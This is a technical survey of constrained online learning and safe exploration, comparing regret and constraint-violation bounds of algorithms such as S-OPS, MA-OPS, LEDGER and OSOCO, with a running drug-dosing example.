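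Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the learner knows the baseline's cost exactly, but they also show how to drop this assumption. The learner first plays only the baseline until it has a cautious estimate of the margin that is at least half the true value. This takes 1/s² rounds, up to constants and logarithms, and all of them are safe. The learner therefore needs a margin but doesn't need to know its size in advance.

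The baseline's own performance matters too. Genalti and colleagues mix an optimistic strategy with the strategy that has the largest margin, which they assume the learner knows. The part of their regret bound that comes from the constraint grows with the square root of

Σ (loss of the baseline − loss of the best feasible strategy)².

If the baseline is worse by 0.1 per round, this part is ten times smaller than if it is worse by 1. The lower bound shows that this dependence is real, so a good baseline with a small margin can be a better start than the margin alone suggests.

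### Why the regret is √T/s

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, apply mixing to reinforcement learning. They study constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), in which a policy sets the probability of each action in each state. An adversary may change the losses between episodes, but costs come from a fixed, unknown distribution. The learner sees losses and costs only along the path it takes. The constraint limits the policy's expected total cost per episode.

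The optimistic algorithm, SV-OPS, needs no safe start and has regret and total violation of order √T. The always-feasible algorithm, S-OPS, computes an optimistic policy in the same way, then flips a weighted coin before each episode to choose between that policy and the baseline. In the first episode it has no data, so it sets the weight as if the optimistic policy had the highest possible cost.

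Each baseline episode can add a constant to the regret, so the main question is how often S-OPS plays the baseline. By the mixing rule, λ = (1 − λ)e/s in every episode, which gives

Σ λ_t = (1/s) · Σ (1 − λ_t)e_t.

The weight 1 − λ_t is the probability that S-OPS plays the candidate and so gets data about it. The estimated excess of a candidate soon falls if S-OPS plays it often, and has little weight in the sum if S-OPS plays it rarely. The weighted sum is therefore of order √T, and playing the baseline adds regret of order √T/s.

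Stradi and colleagues originally proved only a √T/s² bound for margins below 1, because they bounded the excess without its weight. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) proves the better bound. Both papers use the same algorithm, so the tenfold improvement in the bound at s = 0.1 comes from the analysis alone.

### Using a small margin to find a larger one

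The learner's known baseline may have a tiny margin while other policies have a large one. Zuo and Stradi write ρ for the largest margin that any policy attains. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, uses the known baseline to search safely for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, then passes that policy to S-OPS as the new baseline.

The search repeats these steps:

1. Find the policy that could have the largest margin given the data so far. With high probability, this optimistic margin is at least ρ.
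2. Stop if the known baseline already has at least half the optimistic margin.
3. Otherwise, compute the margin that the new policy certainly has. If this pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic one, adopt the policy and stop.
4. If neither test succeeds, mix the new policy with the old baseline by the rule above until the coin selects the new policy once. Update the estimates and start again.

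The search continues only while the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic margins is more than ρ/2, so the gaps over n trials add up to more than nρ/2. Because each trial of a new policy reduces uncertainty, they also add up to at most about C√n, where C depends on the size of the problem. So n is less than about 4C²/ρ², and the gaps add up to at most about 2C²/ρ.

Before each trial, the learner plays the baseline e/s times on average, and e is never larger than the gap. The search therefore uses the baseline about 2C²/(sρ) times. Since s is at most ρ, this is the larger of the two counts, apart from constants. The total regret of MA-OPS is of order

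√T/ρ + 1/(sρ),

and with high probability every episode satisfies the constraint. The small margin s now affects only a one-off term that doesn't grow with T.

Take s = 0.001, ρ = 0.1 and a million rounds with losses between 0 and 1, so that regret can't exceed 1,000,000. DOPE+, a 2025 algorithm for random losses, is included for comparison. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Algorithm | Order of regret | Value |
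| --- | --- | --- |
| S-OPS, original analysis | √T/s² | 1,000,000,000 |
| DOPE+ | √T/s + 1/s² | 2,000,000 |
| S-OPS, new analysis | √T/s | 1,000,000 |
| MA-OPS | √T/ρ + 1/(sρ) | 20,000 |

Only the MA-OPS figure is informative here. Its two terms are both 10,000, and they are equal whenever T = 1/s², whatever ρ is. In shorter runs the search term is larger. At 10,000 rounds the search term alone equals the largest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual bounds also depend on the numbers of states, actions and steps, and the search term includes a factor of the number of states cubed.

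### The lower bound, first half: correcting a tiny overshoot

Zuo and Stradi prove that no always-feasible algorithm can improve on either term by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Each half of the proof uses two problems with a single state, three actions and a cost limit of ½.

In the first half, the baseline has cost ½ − s and a second action has cost ½ − ρ. Both have loss ½. The third action has loss 0, and its cost is either ½ or ½ + ε, where ε = 1/(8√T). As in the earlier two-slope argument, T measurements are too few to tell these two values apart.

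If the third action exceeds the limit by ε, a safe lottery has to offset the excess. The most efficient way is to give the action with slack ρ a share of ε/(ε + ρ), or about ε/ρ, which is where the factor 1/ρ comes from. The learner has to keep up this offset even when the third action is exactly at the limit and no offset is needed.

With a million rounds and ρ = 0.1, ε is 0.000125. The learner must give the other actions a total weight of at least 1,250 rounds, which results in a regret of about 620. The known margin s does not affect these figures, because the action with slack ρ is available from the start.

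Stradi and colleagues had already proved that this √T/ρ term applies to any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T. In the example, playing the third action every time causes no regret in either problem and a total violation of at most εT, which is √T/8, or 125. An algorithm allowed that much violation can avoid the term, but one limited to a violation of 5, or of T^(0.4) in a long enough run, cannot. The term therefore comes from keeping violation below order √T, and requiring zero violation doesn't increase it.

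### The second half: a margin too small to explore with

The 1/(sρ) term does depend on strict feasibility. In this construction, the baseline is the only action with a loss, and the learner doesn't know which of the other two is safe:

| Action | Loss | Mean cost, first problem | Mean cost, second problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1 | ½ − s | ½ − s |
| Action 1 | 0 | ½ − ρ | ½ + 2ρ |
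| Action 2 | 0 | ½ + 2ρ | ½ − ρ |

Until the learner can tell the problems apart, its lottery has to be safe in both. Adding the two constraints together shows that actions 1 and 2 can then have a combined probability of at most

2s/(ρ + 2s).

When s is small, this is about 2s/ρ. Each observation of action 1 or 2 provides information of order ρ², since the means differ by 3ρ between the problems. The information per round is therefore of order (s/ρ) · ρ² = sρ, so the learner needs about 1/(sρ) rounds and spends most of them on the baseline.

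With s = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the uncertain actions have means of 0.4 and 0.7, and the learner can try them in only 2% of rounds. Telling such means apart with about 95% confidence takes around 30 observations, so the learner needs about 1,500 rounds, each with a regret of nearly 1. If the baseline's margin were 0.025, the learner could try the uncertain actions in a third of the rounds and would need only 90 rounds.

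The constant in the theorem is much smaller than this suggests. Zuo and Stradi prove a regret of at least 1/(1152·sρ), which is about 9 here, while the corresponding term in the upper bound is 10,000 before constants. The theorem shows how regret depends on the two margins, but gives little information about how large the regret is.

A learner that may violate the constraint can avoid nearly all of this regret. It can choose between actions 1 and 2 with equal probability for 30 rounds, at an average cost of 0.55, which gives a total violation of 1.5 and zero regret. In this example, a small, fixed violation replaces about 1,500 units of regret.

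### Learning the safe start by violating the constraint

Stradi and colleagues use the same idea when the learner has no safe start. Their third algorithm, CV-OPS, requires only that some policy has slack. It begins with a game between two learning methods. One chooses policies to keep costs low, while the other puts weight on whichever constraint the policies violate most. Together they push the policies towards the one with margin ρ.

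The signed slack accumulated over t episodes is roughly ρt minus an error of order √(t log t). CV-OPS stops the game once the measured slack clearly exceeds the possible errors. It then uses a random mixture of all the policies played so far as its baseline. With high probability, the cautious estimate of this baseline's margin is at least ρ/2. From then on, CV-OPS runs S-OPS and stays feasible.

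All the violation therefore occurs during the search, and the total is at most of order 1/ρ⁴, however long the run. The regret is of order √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ for margins below 1. Using Zuo and Stradi's sharper analysis of S-OPS in the second phase would reduce the first term to √T/ρ.

A constant in T can still be enormous. Even for one-step episodes with δ = 0.05 and both learning methods' constants set to 1, the paper's bound on the search is about

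(37/ρ)⁴ episodes.

With ρ = 0.1 that is 19 billion, so the bound is vacuous for a run of a million episodes. Stradi and colleagues note that the exponent would fall from four to two if the policy-learning method had a regret bound without a logarithm, which would reduce 19 billion to about 137,000.

The fourth power looks avoidable even with the logarithm. The search ends roughly when t exceeds (C/ρ)² · log t, where C combines the constants. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.1, that takes about 650 episodes, whereas 1/ρ⁴ gives 10,000. The search is probably much shorter than the theorem guarantees, but the paper has no experiments to confirm this.

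Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, find the same pattern when a learner has several goals to balance, such as speed and energy use. If it knows a strictly safe policy and that policy's costs, it never violates the constraints. If it knows the policy but not the costs, it can run the policy to estimate them cautiously, still without violation. If it knows neither, it has to search, and its total violation is at most a constant.

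### Tightening the constraint

A different approach is to aim for a slightly stricter limit than the real one and relax it over time. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, do this with a running counter for each constraint. With costs measured relative to a limit of zero, the counter follows the rule

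Q_{t+1} = max(0, Q_t + cost_t + ε_t), where ε_t is proportional to 1/√t.

In each round, the learner picks the action that maximizes optimistic reward minus a penalty. The penalty is the action's cost times the counter Q_t, divided by a term of order √t. When Q_t is large, the penalty steers the learner away from high-cost actions until Q_t falls again.

The extra ε_t removes the violation. The counter rises by at least cost_t + ε_t in every round, so the signed sum of costs is at most the counter minus the sum of the ε_t. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected counter grows no faster than √t. They choose ε_t so that its sum also grows like √t but with a larger coefficient. The difference is a constant minus √t, which becomes negative after a fixed number of rounds.

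The stricter limit adds about ε_t/ρ of regret per round, because the learner can meet it by mixing the best policy with one that has slack ρ. The total over the run is of order √T/ρ. The learner doesn't need a safe action as input, but it does need a positive lower bound on ρ.

After the fixed time, net violation is zero, meaning that the running total of expected costs is within the limit, but individual actions can still exceed it. One of the paper's applications is assigning hospital patients to wards under limits on capacity, fairness and nursing time. Letting quiet periods offset busy ones is reasonable for a ward's average workload, but not for drug doses.

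The guarantees in this section compare as follows, showing only T and the margins, for margins below 1:

| Algorithm | What it needs | Regret | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SV-OPS | A feasible policy exists | √T | Total: √T |
| S-OPS | Known baseline with margin s | √T/s | None in any episode |
| MA-OPS | Known baseline with margin s | √T/ρ + 1/(sρ) | None in any episode |
| CV-OPS | A policy with slack exists | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | Total: 1/ρ⁴ |
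| Liu and colleagues | A positive lower bound on ρ | √T/ρ + 1/ρ³ | Net: zero after about 1/ρ⁴ rounds |

The fixed time in the last row is long under the theorem's bound. With a single constraint, the bound on net violation reaches zero after about 250,000 rounds when ρ = ½ and about 26 million when ρ = 0.1. The hospital simulation tightened the constraints less than the theorem requires, and the running totals for its three types of constraint reached zero within 32, 50 and 54 rounds.

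Liu and colleagues also compared their method with the always-feasible algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues on a problem with four actions, and their method had much lower regret. But the mean costs were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 with a limit of 0.5, so every action was feasible. The result shows that caution can add a lot of regret when the limit turns out to rule out no actions. It doesn't test how well either method handles a limit that binds.

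In the main version of the algorithm, the learner also sees the costs of all available actions before choosing one. Liu and colleagues give a variant for linear costs that the learner sees only after choosing. Its regret is of order (d/ρ)√T + d⁴/ρ³, and its net violation vanishes after about (d²/ρ⁴) · log²T rounds, so the waiting time now depends on T.

Tightening can also control total violation, but the known guarantee has much higher regret. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a safety margin that shrinks like t^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. This keeps total violation constant, up to logarithmic factors, in sufficiently long runs, but regret is of order T^(5/6). At a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

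The slower decay makes sense because total violation is the stricter measure. With net violation, slack in one episode can offset a violation in another, so the tightening only has to cover the accumulated error. With total violation, it has to cover the error of each episode's policy separately. After a million episodes, a margin of t^(−1/6) is still 0.1, while a margin of 1/√t is 0.001.

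## What happens when the constraint changes from round to round?

The always-feasible algorithms so far all need the constraint, or at least its mean, to stay the same so that old measurements remain valid. Suppose the drug arrives in batches of different strengths, one batch per patient. The limit is still 12 points, but the slope can range from 1 to 3 points per mg, and a laboratory reports it only after the patient has taken the dose.

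A doctor who must stay feasible can then never give more than 4 mg, because even after half a million batches with a slope of 2, the next might have a slope of 3. If all million batches turn out to have a slope of 2, the best dose was 6 mg and the doctor has forgone 2 million mg.

A doctor who may exceed the limit can give the highest dose that all earlier batches would have allowed. The first patient gets 10 mg. If the slope is 2, that patient is 8 points over the limit, and the dose falls to 6 mg. If a batch with a slope of 3 arrives later, one more patient is 6 points over, and the dose falls to 4 mg. The total violation is 14 points. The total cannot exceed 30 points for any sequence of batches, because each excess is at most three times the resulting cut in the dose, and the cuts add up to at most 10 mg.

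Strict feasibility can therefore lose 2 million mg here, while the alternative loses at most 30 points. When constraints can change arbitrarily, most research aims for low total violation rather than none.

### Which benchmark can a learner match?

The benchmark dose has to be feasible for every batch, so it is 4 mg once a batch with a slope of 3 has arrived. A less restricted benchmark would only have to satisfy the constraint on average over the run. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that when an adversary chooses the constraints, no algorithm can keep both its regret against this benchmark and its violation sublinear.

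A small budget problem shows the difficulty. In each round, the learner picks a spending level x between 0 and 1. During the first half of the run, level x earns x and overspends the budget by x. During the second half, no level earns anything, and one of two things happens:

- Level x saves x. The fixed level 1 then balances over the whole run and earns T/2.
- Spending has no effect on the budget. Only level 0 then stays within it.

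The learner has to choose its first-half levels without knowing which case will follow. If those levels add up to X, its regret is T/2 − X in the first case and its violation is X in the second, so the two always sum to T/2.

Yu and colleagues explain that later work avoids this result by requiring the benchmark to satisfy the constraint in every round. In the budget problem, only level 0 does so, and any learner earns at least as much as level 0. The usual assumption, called common feasibility, is that at least one action satisfies all the constraints. This makes sublinear regret possible, but the benchmark may be much worse than the best action on average.

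A learner can also aim for a fraction of the stronger benchmark's reward. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier algorithms that guarantee a share of ρ/(1+ρ) when some strategy stays within the limit by a margin of at least ρ in every round. If costs exceed the limit by at most 1, the same mixing rule as before shows that putting weight ρ/(1+ρ) on the stronger benchmark and the rest on the strategy with the margin is feasible in every round. With ρ = 0.1, the guaranteed share is only about 9%.

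### Constraints that the learner sees exactly

In the standard version of the problem, the learner acts and then sees that round's full loss and constraint functions. Regret of order √T is unavoidable even without constraints, so researchers have focused on reducing the constraint violation that comes with it.

In 2022, Guo and colleagues reached total violation of order T^(3/4). Sinha and Vaze reduced this to √T·log T in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024). Their algorithm adds to each loss a penalty whose weight grows exponentially with the violation so far, then runs gradient descent on the sum. For any fixed dimension, Sarkar and Sinha removed the logarithm in *A Geometric Approach to Constrained Online Learning* (2026).

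Sarkar and Sinha analysed a simple projection algorithm that Vaze and Sinha had proposed in 2025. After each round t, the algorithm takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point of S_t, the set of actions that satisfy every constraint up to round t. Projecting loses no information here because the learner sees the full constraint whatever it plays. In the two-drug example, projection was a poor choice because it removed the untested drug, so the learner could never learn about it.

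The best feasible action x* lies in every S_t, so projection never moves the learner further from it, and the usual √T regret bound for gradient descent still holds. Violations occur because the learner chooses x_t from S_{t−1} before seeing the new constraint, which may exclude x_t. The violation is then at most the constraint's slope times the distance from x_t to S_t.

The remaining step is to bound the sum of these distances. In one dimension, each projection shortens the interval of allowed actions by at least the distance moved, so the sum is at most the length of the original interval. The same argument limited the violation to 30 points in the batch example. In higher dimensions, the adversary can cut off a small corner of the set where the learner is and leave the set almost as large as before, so it can repeat this many times.

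The constant in Sarkar and Sinha's bound can grow faster than any polynomial in the dimension d. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) replaces a factor of order d^(d/2) with one of order √(d log d). In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, this reduces the factor from 100,000 to about 5.

The algorithm keeps a point that satisfies all the constraints so far and plays it one round later. Whenever a new constraint shrinks the set of feasible points, a separate method computes a short move. The algorithm makes this move if the point's cumulative loss stays low enough, and otherwise jumps to the feasible point with the lowest total loss so far. Regret and total violation are both of order √T, or log T if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. However, the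 algorithm has to find exact constrained minimisers.

### How projections use up area and perimeter

*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, March 2026) proves that the projection algorithm has total violation of order T^(1/3) in two dimensions. This refuted many researchers' belief that an algorithm with √T regret could not avoid total violation of order √T in two or more dimensions.

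Suppose a new constraint forces the learner to move a distance p. Draw a line through the point where it lands, at right angles to the move. All of the new set lies on the far side of this line. Let w be the length of the line inside the old set. The triangle formed by the learner's old position and the two ends of that line belongs to the old set but not to the new one. Removing it has two effects:

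- The area of the set falls by at least pw/2.
- The perimeter falls by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

For a set of diameter 1 and a move of 0.01, if the width w is also 0.01, the area may fall by only 0.00005, but the perimeter falls by at least 0.006. If w is 1, the perimeter may fall by only 0.0001, but the area falls by at least 0.005. The argument is weakest when w is about 0.1, where the guaranteed falls are 0.001 in perimeter and 0.0005 in area.

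The set starts with a perimeter of at most π and an area of at most π/4, and neither can increase, so fewer than 5,000 moves of length 0.01 are possible. In general, the possible number of moves of length p is of order p^(−3/2). If all T rounds force a move, p can be at most of order T^(−2/3), which gives a total distance of order T^(1/3). The full bound on total violation is 4GD·T^(1/3), where G is the steepest slope and D is the diameter.

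The progress looks like this for algorithms whose regret is of order √T:

| Result | Total violation | Value at T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | √T·log T | 13,800 |
| Sarkar and Sinha, 2026 | √T, fixed dimension | 1,000 |
| Balasundaram and colleagues, 2026 | T^(1/3), two dimensions | 100 |

An algorithm can also reduce violation by accepting more regret. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) achieves regret of about √T + T^β and total violation of about T^(1−β), where the designer chooses β. For example, β = 2/3 gives regret of order T^(2/3) and violation of order T^(1/3) in any fixed dimension. In d dimensions, the general version needs about T^d operations per round, which is 10¹² for a million rounds in two dimensions.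 There is an efficient version for smooth losses and constraints.

### A lower bound for the projection algorithm

Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the projection algorithm's violation in two dimensions is actually bounded by a constant. Their own follow-up in July 2026 contradicts this. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) constructs a problem on which its violation is at least of order

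T^((d−1)/(2d)),

which is T^(1/4) in two dimensions and T^(1/3) in three. The exponent approaches ½ as the dimension grows, so the √T upper bound is close to the best possible for this algorithm in high dimensions.

In two dimensions, the adversary starts with a disc and draws about √T circles inside it, with radii shrinking from 1 to ½. It marks about T^(1/4) points on each circle. When the learner reaches a marked point, a new constraint cuts off a small cap of the disc around that point, just deep enough to touch the next circle. This leaves the learner outside the feasible set by about 1/(2√T). The losses then push the learner to the next marked point, which is still feasible, and the adversary repeats the cut.

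For a million rounds, ignoring constants, there are 1,000 circles with 32 points each. Each of the 32,000 cuts causes an excess of about 0.0005, for a total of 16. The adversary can't cut more often because gradient descent takes small steps, so the learner needs about 32 rounds to move from one point to the next.

This result applies only to the projection algorithm. For √T-regret algorithms in general, the best lower bound on total violation that Balasundaram and colleagues cite is of order √d and does not depend on T. It therefore remains open whether total violation must grow with the number of rounds when constraints are revealed exactly.

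### When noise and change look the same

The results above depend on exact constraint values. Aggarwal studies the case where the constraint can change and the learner observes its value only with noise. The result for total violation is very different in this case.

In the dosing example, consider two possible situations. In both, the doctor knows that the score rises by 2 points per mg.

- **Measurement error:** Every patient's true score is exactly 2 points per mg, but the laboratory's reading is 1 point too high or too low, with equal probability.
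- **Real variation:** The readings are exact, but each patient's true score is 1 point higher or lower than 2 points per mg would give, again with equal probability.

The doctor sees the same readings whether the variation is measurement error or real, and can't tell which it is from any amount of data. The best dose is 6 mg if it is measurement error, but if it is real, only doses up to 5.5 mg keep every patient within the limit.

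In the first situation, with measurement error, a dose of 6 mg has no regret, but in the second it puts half the patients 1 point over the limit, an average excess of 0.5 points. A dose of 5.5 mg never breaks the limit, but in the first situation it forgoes 0.5 mg per patient. The forgone benefit in the first situation and the average excess in the second add up to exactly 0.5 at any dose between these two, and to at least 0.5 at any other dose. The sum over a million patients is therefore at least 500,000, whatever doses the doctor chooses.

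Aggarwal proves this for any learner. If the score rises by 1 per unit of the action and the random shift has size θ ≤ ½, then expected regret, expected total violation, or both must be at least θT/3. The adversary can draw all the shifts before the run begins, so it doesn't need to react to the learner.

### Knowing the noise helps very little

The example works because the doctor doesn't know how noisy the laboratory's readings are. If their error distribution were known, real variation would show up as extra spread. Aggarwal shows that with normally distributed noise of known size, the readings reveal this variation very slowly.

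Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point, and patients' true scores also vary by ±s. This variation adds s² to the variance of the readings. From T readings, the doctor can estimate the variance only to within about 1/√T, so variation of size T^(−1/4) can go unnoticed. Over T patients, it adds up to regret or violation of order T^(3/4). For a million patients, that is about 0.03 points each and 30,000 points in total, ignoring constant factors.

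An adversary can hide more than this by comparing two distributions of patients that have the same variance but different largest values. The largest value is what matters, because the benchmark has to be feasible for the most sensitive patient. Matching further moments, such as the average fourth power, makes the two distributions even harder to distinguish through the noise. As the number of matched moments rises, the exponent moves from 3/4 to 7/8 and on towards 1. With the best choice for each T, regret or total violation is at least of order

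T · (log log T / log T)².

So no algorithm can keep both below, for example, T^0.99 in long runs. The theorem doesn't rule out a rate such as T/log T, which is sublinear but of little practical use.

The constants are small, though. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the explicit bound is only about 220 at a million rounds, and it stays below √T until roughly 40 million rounds. The linear bound for unknown noise is a more serious obstacle in runs of ordinary length.

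### What a signed total still allows

Measurement errors largely cancel in a sum of signed values, but not in a sum of positive parts. If an action is exactly at the limit and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the positive part of each reading averages about 0.4. Over a million rounds, a learner that added up positive parts would record a total violation of about 400,000, even though the action never exceeded the limit. The signed sum of the same errors would typically be around 1,000 in magnitude.

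Aggarwal's algorithm LEDGER therefore controls budget violation, which lets safe rounds offset unsafe ones only within the same interval. It keeps a running balance of the observed overspend, and each round goes as follows:

1. Set a weight that grows exponentially with the balance and is zero when the balance is zero.
2. Play the current action, and observe noisy gradients of the loss and the constraint and a noisy constraint value.
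3. Take a gradient step that adds the loss gradient to the constraint gradient times the weight, then project onto the known action set.
4. Add the observed value to the balance, cutting off extreme readings and subtracting a small correction. If the balance is negative, reset it to zero.

The reset keeps slack from early rounds from offsetting later violations. The algorithm fixes the weight before the new readings arrive, so an unlucky reading can't affect both the weight and the gradient the weight multiplies.

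LEDGER has expected regret of order √T and expected budget violation of order √(T log T) over T rounds. It requires some action to satisfy the constraint in every round, but it doesn't require any action to satisfy it with slack. For a million rounds, with a diameter, gradient bound and noise level of 1, Aggarwal's formulas give bounds of about 4,400 on regret and 130,000 on budget violation. Neither quantity can exceed 1,000,000, so the budget guarantee is meaningful but weak for this number of rounds.

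Aggarwal also shows that the logarithm is necessary. The example uses actions x between 0 and 1, a reward equal to the action, and a constraint that is either h(x − 1) or hx for a small h. The first constraint allows every action, so the best choice is 1, while the second allows only 0. The two constraints differ only by the constant h, which the learner has to detect through the noise.

To keep its regret near √T under the first constraint, the learner can afford to play low actions in only about a 1/√T share of the rounds. It must therefore continue with high actions until the evidence against them is strong enough to be misleading only about once in √T runs. This takes more data than an ordinary 95% test, and the extra rounds of overspending account for the logarithm. In general, an algorithm with worst-case regret R must have worst-case budget violation of at least

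(σ/2) · √(T · log(T/(4R))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 1, T = 1,000,000 and R = 1,000, this is about 1,170. Insisting on budget violation of order √T forces linear regret. A cap of exactly √T implies regret of at least 4,600 at a million rounds and 46,000 at ten million.

### Why zero violation is possible for a fixed noisy constraint

OSOCO, from Hutchinson and colleagues, also works from noisy values, yet it has √T regret and no violation. Aggarwal's lower bounds don't contradict this because their assumptions differ:

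| | OSOCO | Budget lower bound | Random shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True constraint | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed or changing, and the learner can't tell which |
| Known action with slack | Yes | No | Yes, a dose of zero |
| Benchmark must satisfy | The fixed constraint | The fixed constraint | Every round's actual constraint |
| Result | √T regret, no violation | √T regret requires budget violation of √(T log T) | Regret or total violation is linear |

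The budget example shows that a fixed constraint isn't enough by itself. If the constraint is hx, no action has any slack, and a learner that must stay feasible can only play 0. If the constraint were really h(x − 1), always playing 0 would give linear regret. This is the same difficulty as with drug C, which the doctor could never try because the existing treatment was already at the limit.

A safe start doesn't help with the random shifts, however. The doctor knows that a dose of zero is at least 11 points under the limit and can collect unlimited data from there, but still can't tell whether the spread in the readings comes from the laboratory or from the patients. OSOCO avoids the question by assuming that the constraint is fixed and that all the spread is noise.

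A fixed constraint is even easier to handle without noise. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) proves √T regret with no violation in any round. After each ordinary gradient step, its algorithm takes a step down the constraint function, with a length set by the current constraint value.

### Random constraints that hold on average

If real variation between patients is random and independent, a designer may limit only the mean score. The doctor can then treat the variation as noise, and 6 mg is the right dose in both situations above.

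Hutchinson and colleagues use this idea to extend OSOCO to random linear constraints. Each round's constraint is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution, and the learner sees its value only at the action it played. Since each draw is the mean constraint plus a random deviation, the algorithm can estimate the mean as before. Expected regret is of order d√T, and the expected constraint value stays within the limit in every round. The learner must know an action that has slack on average and that action's mean constraint value. Zuo and Stradi use the same convention for costs in reinforcement learning.

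Because the limit applies only to the mean, a constant dose of 6 mg still leaves half the patients above 12 points, and the total violation of the actual scores grows linearly with the number of patients.

Yu and colleagues give an algorithm for random convex constraints that works even when no action has any slack. The learner sees each constraint exactly after the round, and the algorithm achieves expected regret of order √T and expected signed violation of order √T·log T. Drift-plus-penalty, the 2017 algorithm from the comparison with OSOCO, had already achieved √T for both, but its violation bound was proportional to 1/ρ, a bound that fails when the margin ρ is zero.

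Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues allow the mean constraints to change as well. Their learner chooses a probability distribution over a finite set of actions, and they assume that some distribution satisfies every round's mean constraint with slack. They measure change by C, the distance from each round's mean constraint to one fixed reference, summed over all rounds. C is zero if the mean never changes and of order T in the worst case.

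If the learner sees every action's constraint values after each round, regret and total violation of the mean constraints are both of order √T + C. For a million rounds and C = 1,000, that is 2,000 before constants. Regret here is measured against the benchmark that only has to satisfy the mean constraints on average over the run. These bounds are consistent with the 2009 impossibility result, because the two cases in the budget problem require C to be of order T.

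If the learner sees the constraint value only for the action it played, the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound rises to √T + C√T. At C = 1,000 this bound exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing. Extending uniform exploration to T^(3/4) rounds lowers regret to order T^(3/4) + C·T^(1/4), or about 63,000, with violation of about 33,000.

### Slow changes

Feasibility in every round is also possible if the constraint changes slowly enough. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) assumes that no action's constraint value changes by more than δ from one round to the next. After each round, the learner sees the loss and constraint functions exactly. It then picks the action that would have been best in that round if the limit had been tighter by δ. Since the constraint value can rise by at most δ, this action will be feasible in the next round.

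The learner needs a known feasible action for the first round, and every round must have some action with a fixed amount of slack. Regret compares the learner with the best feasible action for each separate round, which is a more demanding benchmark than one fixed action. For strongly convex losses, it is of order

√((V_f + V_g)·T),

where V_f measures how much the losses change over the whole run and V_g = δT does the same for the constraint. If the losses don't change and δ is 0.001, this is about 32,000 for a million rounds.

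Solving a constrained problem in every round can be slow, so Hamoud and colleagues also give a version that adds a penalty for the constraint and adjusts the penalty's weight over time. This version also has no violation, and its regret is still sublinear if the losses and constraints change slowly enough.

Suppose the slope in the dosing example stays near 2 points per mg and the score at any dose changes by at most δ = 0.001 points between patients. The tightened limit and the drift together add at most about 800 mg of regret over a million patients. If δ is 0.1, the tightening alone adds about 50,000 mg, and this regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. Regret can be sublinear only if δ shrinks as the run gets longer.

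The method can't handle the batches at the start of this section. With those batches, the score at 10 mg can change by 20 points between patients, so δ would be 20. The tightened limit would then be −8 points, which even a dose of zero would exceed.

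## When is feasibility in every round worth the slower learning?

Under a fixed constraint, an always-feasible algorithm typically has more regret but less violation than an optimistic one. To choose between them, a designer has to compare regret and violation on a common scale. The choice depends on how much harm a violation does and what form the harm takes.

### The break-even price

Suppose first that harm is proportional to total violation, at a price of λ units of reward per unit of violation. (This λ is unrelated to the least-squares penalty.) An algorithm with regret R and total violation V then costs R + λV. The always-feasible algorithm has V = 0, so it is cheaper when λ is above

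λ* = (always-feasible regret − optimistic regret) / optimistic violation.

In the dosing example with a million patients, the pessimistic doctor falls 3,000 mg short of the benchmark. The optimistic doctor has no shortfall but exceeds the limit by 6,000 points in total. The two doctors therefore do equally well if each point over the limit is as bad as a shortfall of 0.5 mg. This break-even rate doesn't depend on the length of the trial, because both totals grow like √T.

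The same 0.5 is also the benefit, in milligrams, that the drug gives per point of side effects, since each extra milligram adds 2 points. If a point above the limit did less harm than that, even a doctor who knew the slope exactly would do better to ignore the limit. The calculation does not count the extra 3,000 mg that patients received above the benchmark as a gain for the optimistic doctor. Counting it doubles the break-even harm to 1 mg per point.

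The general bounds lead to a similar rule. Gangrade and Saligrama have an always-feasible algorithm, S-COLTS, which solves a randomly perturbed problem and then shrinks the solution towards the safe starting action. Its main regret term is larger than that of their optimistic R-COLTS by a factor of

1 + (reward gap of the safe starting action) / (starting margin),

which they describe as the "price" of always being safe. R-COLTS has regret and violation of the same order, so if the hidden constants were equal, λ* would be the gap divided by the margin. A starting dose of zero has a gap of 6 mg and a margin of 12 points, which again gives 0.5. A start with a gap of 1 mg and a margin of 0.1 points would give 10. The hidden constants needn't be equal, so the rule is only a rough guide.

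The break-even point is higher in the simulation by Chen and colleagues. Safe-LTS had a regret of about 7,000, while DOSLB had almost none and a total violation of about 800. The two methods therefore break even when one unit of violation is as bad as losing 7,000/800, or roughly 9, units of reward.

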